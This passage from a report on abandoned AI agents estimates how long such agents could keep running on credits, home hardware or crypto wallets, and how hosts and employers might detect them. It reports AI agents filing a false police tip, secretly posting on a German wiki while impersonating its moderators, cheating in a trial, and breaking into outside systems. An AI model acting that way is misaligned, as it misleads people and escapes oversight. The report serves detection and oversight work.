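The endowment's currency may be the larger risk. Arweave holds the endowment in its own tokens, so its value also depends on the token's price, as the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive points out. If the token lost 90% of its value, the endowment would pay for 20 years of storage instead of 200, and storage costs would have to fall 5% a year to make up the difference.

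According to Permaweb Journal, tokens in Arweave's endowment stay out of circulation until the network needs them to cover storage costs. Arweave launched in 2018, so about eight of the 200 years its assumption covers have passed. The price rises of 2026 show that hardware costs don't fall every year, although one year of rises would do little damage if the long decline resumed.

The plan also ultimately relies on goodwill. According to an explanation that Coinlive republished, Arweave's data should become so small and cheap to store that somebody will copy it into whatever system comes next.

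An agent could preserve its instructions and notes on Arweave so that they wouldn't vanish with its host. This would remove one weakness in Hu and Fangting's story of a stranger reviving an agent decades later. But Arweave's endowment pays only for storage, not for running the agent or its model.

### Prepaid computing on the Internet Computer

The Internet Computer is a blockchain network that stores and runs programs called canisters. Each canister has a balance of prepaid "cycles", which it spends on storage and computation. A trillion cycles cost about $1, according to skills.sh's *cycles-management*.

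RareSkills, which teaches blockchain programming, puts the cost of storage at about $5 per gigabyte per year, so storing a 10-megabyte program costs about 5 cents a year. At that price, $50 would store it for a thousand years. Running the program costs extra, as does contacting an outside web server. An agent there that used an ordinary model provider would contact outside servers often and would still need a working account with the provider.

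The network doesn't assume that costs will fall or that the balance will earn interest. It uses the simpler runway calculation, with a safety margin called the freezing threshold. This works in three stages:

1. While the balance is above the threshold, the program runs normally.
2. Below the threshold, the program freezes. It stops accepting new requests that would change anything, but its data remains and a top-up revives it.
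3. At zero, the network deletes the program's code and data. The Internet Computer's own guide says that only the identification number survives.

According to *Cycles management*, the default freezing threshold is enough cycles to last 30 days, and a developer can raise it. Raising it to 90 days would freeze the program two months sooner but leave more time to recover it. The final deletion is irreversible, so a program on this network can't remain unfunded but recoverable for decades.

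Automatic top-ups can postpone this, but they can fail. In *The cycles is sufficient but frozen in advance*, Haida describes a system that was supposed to add cycles when a program's balance fell below about 1 trillion, but the program froze at about 0.9 trillion before the top-up could happen. Another forum member suggested that the program was using more memory than before, which would have raised the number of cycles needed for the same number of days. Haida's team noticed within hours and added cycles by hand, which nobody would do for an abandoned program. The app-building service Caffeine offers to watch the balance for its customers, but their programs then depend on Caffeine as well.

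### Case 1: prepaid credits and a small rented server

Suppose the history society's agent has $50 of credits with auto-reload off, and its server costs $5.35 a month, charged to the teacher's card. The agent sends its model ten requests a day, each with 10,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. The request sizes are guesses, and the model prices are Anthropic's from November 2026.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Daily cost | $50 lasts |
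|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 and $0.50 | 1.25 cents | One year, when the credits expire |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 and $10 | 25 cents | 200 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | 50 cents | 100 days |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $1 | 50 days |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol costs the same as Sonnet 5.5.

The credits will probably run out first. With Sonnet 5.5, the central estimate is 200 days, and the plausible range is seven weeks to a year if the card that pays for the server keeps working. If a relative reports the teacher's death to the bank, the host could suspend the server within weeks.

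The daily cost may rise as the agent's notes grow, because it sends more of them with each request. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Haiku 5.5 when a request has more than 100,000 tokens of input. An agent that exceeded that threshold ten times a day would spend about 51 cents a day, and its $50 would last about 14 weeks instead of a year.

Anthropic bills only for successful requests, so those that fail after the credits run out cost nothing. With OpenAI, a few requests may still succeed after the balance reaches zero, and their cost is deducted from the next credit purchase.

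### Case 2: auto-reload on a company card

An employee sets up an agent on the company's cloud and OpenAI accounts, turns on auto-reload and leaves. Nobody else knows about the agent. The model it uses will be retired in 12 months, and the agent has no fallback.

The rates for the other risks are guesses. If the company cancels the payments at a rate of 0.3 a year, perhaps because someone questions the charge, and the agent's credentials fail at a rate of 0.5 a year, the fixed-date formula gives a mean lifetime of about eight months. The agent has a 45% chance of reaching the model's retirement date, so retirement is the most likely way for it to end. The credentials would fail first in about 34% of cases and the payments in 21%.

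An abandoned agent could plausibly last from three months to three years. It would last three months if someone found it in a quarterly review of spending, and three years if its key almost never failed and it used an alias instead of an exact model name.

An alias can cost more. In September, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for the alias "chat-latest". An agent making ten requests of the size in the first case would cost about $20 a month. A large company might well pay that for years without asking what it was for. An agent spending OpenLife's $15 a day would cost over $450 a month and attract more attention.

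### Case 3: an open-weight model on a home computer

The teacher's agent now runs on a computer in the study with its own copy of a model. This is practical, since Masumori and colleagues ran one of their six agents on a local copy of Gemma 4 26B, though they looked after it throughout. The teacher's agent has no credits that can expire, and no provider can retire its model. If the computer averages 20 watts and electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, both guesses, the agent costs about $32 a year. That cost is included in the household's electricity bill, so nobody sees a separate charge.

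The most likely first failure is that somebody switches off the computer, which happens, at a guess, 0.3 times a year in a house where people still live. Rates of 0.1 a year for hardware failure and 0.2 for a power cut or update after which the agent doesn't start again seem reasonable. Some computers require a password after restarting, and the agent would stay stopped until someone entered it. These rates add up to 0.6 a year, so the mean lifetime is 20 months.

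The range is especially wide, from about two months to five years. If the teacher lived alone and died, the family might clear the house within weeks or months. If the teacher lost interest and the computer sat in a cupboard, restarting by itself after every power cut, the total rate might be only 0.2 a year.

Losing the broadband connection wouldn't stop this agent, although it could no longer publish its posts.

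### Case 4: a cryptocurrency wallet and a decentralised host

Suppose a trader abandons an agent that has a wallet worth $10,000 and runs its own model on a network of rented machines. Assume that renting a machine that can run the model costs $15 a day, which is a guess. If the wallet holds its value and the agent earns nothing, as in most of the trials with real money, the agent can pay for about 22 months.

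The machine's owner may leave the network before then. If the agent can move to another machine by itself, it would lose its hosting only in a wider failure, at a guessed rate of 0.2 a year. Its mean lifetime would then be about 18 months, and it would most likely run out of money first. If the agent can't move, losing its one machine ends it. At a guessed rate of one such loss a year, the mean lifetime drops to 10 months, and the host usually fails before the money runs out.

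The agent would plausibly last between seven months, if it can't move and its wallet loses half its value, and two and a half years, if it can move and the wallet doubles in value. Keeping the money in stablecoins would avoid most of these price changes, but the issuer could freeze the coins.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table changes a single assumption in each case and keeps everything else at the central estimate.

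| Case | Central estimate | Changed assumption | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid credits | 200 days | The model is Fable 5.2 instead of Sonnet 5.5 | 50 days |
| | | The server costs twice as much | 200 days |
| Company card | 8 months | The agent uses an alias that never stops working | 15 months |
| | | The company is half as likely to cancel the payments | 9 months |
| Home computer | 20 months | Nobody ever switches it off | 40 months |
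| | | The hardware is twice as likely to fail | 17 months |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 18 months | The agent can't move to another machine | 10 months |
| | | The wallet loses half its value | 10 months |

The price of the model matters most in the first case, because the credits run out first. The server's price has no effect as long as the card keeps paying, but it would matter if the agent had to be set up again. In *Hetzner's Cheap Cloud Tier Is Unavailable After Two Price Increases*, Schmalbach (2026) found in September that all of Hetzner's cheapest servers were marked unavailable, and that the next option with the same memory cost €19.99 a month instead of €5.99. Somebody restarting a stopped agent could therefore pay much more for the server than its original operator did.

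How long the company's agent lasts depends more on which model is named in its settings file than on a moderate change in how closely the company watches its bills. How long the home computer keeps running depends mainly on the people in the house. The assumption about them is the hardest to check because no provider publishes anything about it.

The cryptocurrency agent's mean lifetime is equally sensitive to the wallet's value and to the agent's ability to move. More money extends it only up to a point, since a failure rate of 0.2 a year would limit it to about five years even with the original Spore.fun agent's $114,072.

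## Who would notice, and by what signs

All of these estimates assume that nobody notices the agent and stops it. To recognise an abandoned agent, somebody has to know both that it is still running and that its operator has gone. Most observers don't know both. The host can see that the retired teacher's machine is on but does not know that the teacher has died. The bank may hear of the death but sees only a monthly charge from a technology company.

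### What each observer can see

| Observer | Can see | Usually can't see | Reason to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Whether the machine is on, its network traffic, its payments | What the agent is for, or whether anyone reads its work | Unpaid bills and complaints of abuse |
| Model provider | The text of each request it receives, the key used and the cost | Requests to other providers; what the operator does with the results | Misuse of its models |
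| Bank or payment company | Charges, failed charges and sometimes a death | What the charge pays for | Fraud and debt |
| Platform where the agent acts | Posts, logins and complaints | The machine, the model and often the operator's real name | Spam |
| People who deal with the agent | Its messages and how it replies | Whether a human approved them | A wrong or annoying message |
| Heirs or liquidators | Bank statements, papers and computers | Accounts under unfamiliar names | Settling the estate or cutting costs |
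| Outside researchers | Public posts and public logs | Payments, private accounts and usually the operator | Research, publicity or selling security products |

The host and the model provider have the most information about a running agent, but they earn money from it, so they have little reason to ask whether the customer is alive as long as the bills are paid and nobody complains. Payment companies look for unusual charges, but an abandoned agent's charges may be very regular.

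The history society's secretary is probably better placed to notice than any company, because the secretary knows that the teacher has died and still gets a reply from the society's address the next morning. But the secretary might assume that another member had taken over the inbox.

The agent itself could find out early, since members' messages of condolence would arrive in the inbox it reads. It would then need someone to tell. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind trial in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems and some began to cheat. About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and raised the alarm, some through formal reports to the organisers, but nobody was watching the reporting channel at the time. An abandoned agent's reports to its operator would also go unread, permanently.

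### The false police tip

Two cases from 2026 give some idea of how long discovery can take. Both involved agents that AI companies were testing, so each agent had an operator who could search its records.

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

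CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's call to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Anthropic may have discovered the problem earlier. Two days after the call, it published an account in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), without naming the organisations involved.

The spam label kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but it also meant nobody asked where the tip had come from. If the agent had been abandoned, no operator would have called the police, and the tip might have stayed in the spam records permanently.

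### The posts on a German wiki

In the other case, agents apparently run by OpenAI exchanged messages on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from public logs. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) adds the date on which a moderator first stepped in.

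| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time since the first post |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents first post on the wiki | |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam | 9 days |
| 21 June | Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appear | 28 days |
| 22 June | The agents abruptly stop, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July | 29 days |
| Late August | Von Arx and Byrd find the posts | About three months |
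| 4 September | They publish their findings | 103 days |

The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026) says that nobody noticed until late August, but it also describes moderators deleting the pages in June. The moderators noticed the pages quickly for such a quiet site, but they seem to have treated them as ordinary spam, much as happened to the police tip.

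It is less clear when OpenAI noticed. Von Arx and Byrd's team infer from the visits that the company found the posts around 21 June and stopped the agents a day later. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters covered it, and that the company didn't say when it found out.

An observer who notices an agent may have no duty to tell anyone. According to Nolan, no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but wouldn't give the date. These rules apply to large model providers, so they would do little to expose a hobbyist's forgotten agent.

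Stan (2026) points out in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that Von Arx and Byrd had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems. They found the posts by searching the open web for signs of agents. After they published the data, others could search faster. Axios reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the posts to an AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Within hours, Wiedermann-Möller was sharing sites that the original report hadn't mentioned.

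Public logs can also help. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a statistics page at Vanderbilt University that showed agents requesting one news address tens of thousands of times. But most of the sites that volunteers found have not yet been traced to any company.

The delays in these cases may be shorter than those for a typical abandoned agent. The agents on the wiki made thousands of edits, and a company would want to correct a false murder tip, while the history society's agent publishes one harmless photograph a day. We also know only about cases that somebody discovered, so the longest delays are missing.

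### How reliable the signs are

An observer could check an agent for several signs of abandonment, but each can appear while the operator is still present and be missing after the operator has gone.

| Sign | Why an attended agent might show it | Why an abandoned agent might not |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered mail to the registered contact | The operator ignores company email | The agent answers the inbox |
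| Disabled owner account | A colleague took over but nobody updated the record | The owner lost interest but still works there |
| No change to settings | The agent works well | The agent changes its own settings |
| Outdated software | The operator avoids updates that might break it | Updates install automatically |
| Failed payments | The card expired | The card still works |
| Activity without any human login | The operator reads the results by email or chat | The agent logs in as the operator |

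Unanswered mail is a weak sign if the message didn't need an answer, and most billing notices don't. A direct question with a deadline works better, and a phone call works better still because the history society's agent can't answer the teacher's phone. Calling thousands of customers would be expensive, so hosts would probably call only after some other sign had made them suspicious.

Failed payments are a useful sign of abandonment because hosts already track them. However, they mostly identify agents that are about to stop anyway. An agent with a working card could run for years without a failed payment.

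Unchanged settings and outdated software are also weak signs, because many people leave a program alone once it works. The two tend to occur together, so finding both is only slightly stronger evidence than finding one. Repeated requests for a retired model would be stronger evidence. An operator who uses an agent's work would normally notice within days that it had stopped, whereas an abandoned agent's gateway might keep sending the same failed request for weeks.

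The last sign in the table, activity without any human login, comes closest to measuring the operator's attention, but it depends on what counts as human contact. MJ Rathbun's operator supervised the agent through replies of a few words, which a host checking only for website logins could have missed. The gateway can detect such contact more reliably because the operator's messages pass through it. A developer could make it pause the agent after, say, 90 days without a message from the operator. Unless this setting were on by default, a cautious operator would have to turn it on before disappearing.

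An observer who controls the agent can also pause it and wait for a complaint. Microsoft (2026) recommends a mild version of this test to companies, in which administrators limit access to an unused agent and assess the effect before deleting it. A lack of complaints after a pause is better evidence of abandonment than an unanswered email, since the operator of a useful agent would soon notice the pause. However, the operator of an agent that runs once a quarter might not notice for three months.

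### Microsoft's search for agents with disabled owners

Microsoft calls an agent orphaned if its owner has left the organisation or has a deactivated account. Its security software includes a ready-made query, a saved search of company records, that finds such agents:

1. The query lists every user account in the organisation that is still enabled.
2. It takes the latest record of each agent, because the database keeps several records of the same agent from different dates.
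3. It removes agents that somebody has already deleted.
4. It compares each remaining agent's owner with the list of enabled accounts, and returns the agents whose owner isn't on it.

The query's description, *AI Agents*, recommends giving each of these agents a new owner or retiring it. Administrators can also quarantine an agent while they decide.

This works because an employer, unlike other observers, has a list of agents with named owners and also knows when those owners leave, since it disables their accounts.

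For the same reason, the query works only inside one organisation. According to Microsoft's *Discover and protect your Copilot Studio AI Agents (Preview)*, the software detects agents in a customer's own "tenant", its separate area of Microsoft's cloud. The customer also needs the right licences and has to opt in. Microsoft's inventory has since grown to include agents on some other companies' clouds and on employees' computers, but it still covers one organisation at a time. No equivalent list exists for hobbyists, because nobody promptly disables their accounts when they die.

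Inside a company, the query misses an agent whose owner has moved to another team, because that person's account is still enabled. It also misses agents that nobody added to the inventory, such as one on a cloud machine that an employee rented privately and expensed. It can also wrongly list an agent that a colleague now looks after if it is still under the old owner's name.

The query doesn't check whether an agent is running, but Microsoft supplies a separate query for published agents that have been dormant for 30 days. Together, the two can identify agents that aren't dormant but whose owner's account is disabled. These are strong candidates for abandonment in the strict sense, though somebody still has to ask the colleagues who use them.

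Someone also has to keep the search up to date. An earlier version reads a database table called AIAgentsInfo, which Microsoft has replaced with AgentsInfo. A company that saved that version and never updated it may no longer be checking all its agents.

### Why most flagged agents could be false alarms

A fairly accurate test for abandoned agents can still be wrong about most of the agents it flags. Suppose a host has 1,000 agents, of which 50 are abandoned, and its test catches 90% of the abandoned agents but also flags 10% of the others. It would flag 45 abandoned agents and 95 that are not abandoned. The example's figures are assumed, because nobody has measured the share of abandoned agents or the accuracy of a test for them.

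| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Attended | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged agents, or 32%, are abandoned. False alarms outnumber correct ones because far more agents are attended than abandoned. If the host switched off every flagged agent, it would disrupt 95 paying customers to stop 45 abandoned agents.

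In general, if *p* is the share of agents that are abandoned, *c* the share of those that the test catches and *f* the share of attended agents that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged agent is abandoned is:

*cp*/(*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The result depends heavily on how common abandonment is. If only 5 of the 1,000 agents were abandoned, about 4% of the flagged agents would actually be abandoned. If the host ran the same test on a group in which half the agents were abandoned, the figure would be 90%. This is a good reason to start with agents whose owners have left, as Microsoft's query does.

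Applying a second test to the 140 flagged agents would also help. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 50 agents would remain flagged, and about 40 of those would be abandoned. The host would miss about 10 abandoned agents in total, instead of 5. The improvement would be smaller if both tests relied on related signs, such as old software and unchanged settings.

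Anthropic ran a staged search of this kind on its own records to look for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A simple scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. One of the four dated from January but was discovered only in August, because an earlier search had left out the relevant transcripts.

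A model provider can therefore search an enormous number of records for something rare. Abandoned agents would be harder to find than break-ins. A break-in usually leaves evidence in the transcript, but the history society's agent might send much the same requests before and after the teacher's death. Anthropic was also searching records of its own tests and internal work, whereas reading customers' requests to check whether the customers were still alive would be much more intrusive.

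### Identifiers and contact records

Three measures could make it easier to find the person behind an agent: the ERC-8004 registry of blockchain agents, Hu and Fangting's rule that every agent have a named heir, and NHI Mgmt Group's advice to tie agents to their owners' employment. Together, they suggest that an agent's messages could carry a label pointing to a record of whom to contact.

Such a label might have shortened the delay in Philadelphia if somebody had read it before the tip disappeared into the spam records. A name chosen by the agent would not be enough. On the German wiki, agents signed themselves "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", according to The Next Web, but anyone could have used those names. Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues found that the agents also impersonated the site's moderators. A host or model provider could issue a more trustworthy label because it knows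 which account pays for the agent.

An abandoned agent's label would lead to someone who no longer answers, so the record would need a second contact who could stop the agent, most obviously the host. Somebody would also have to confirm the record regularly, as Meta already requires each year for developer apps. Otherwise, it could become as uninformative as most entries in the blockchain registry.

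The main objection to a public register is privacy. The register would tie every agent to a named person, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone who uses an agent to run a support group for an embarrassing illness. An operator whose agent annoyed a stranger could be harassed at home. Records that help investigators can also easily expose other people. DseWiki publishes its visitors' internet addresses, which allowed the researchers to connect some of the visits to OpenAI but also exposes everyone else who visits. The researchers removed personal details from their copy of the data before releasing it. The Vanderbilt log displayed one user's access key to anyone who looked.

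A registry could reduce this problem by keeping the names private and forwarding messages to operators. It would still hold a lot of personal data that somebody could steal or demand, and operators who want to hide could give false details. False details matter less for abandoned agents, because their operators were more often careless than secretive.

To detect abandonment, a host only needs to know that some person still has control, not who that person is. An anonymous customer could confirm this once a year by entering a code, but a capable agent with access to the account could enter the code too. Checks that an agent can't pass, such as a call to a known phone number or a look at someone's face, generally reveal who the person is.
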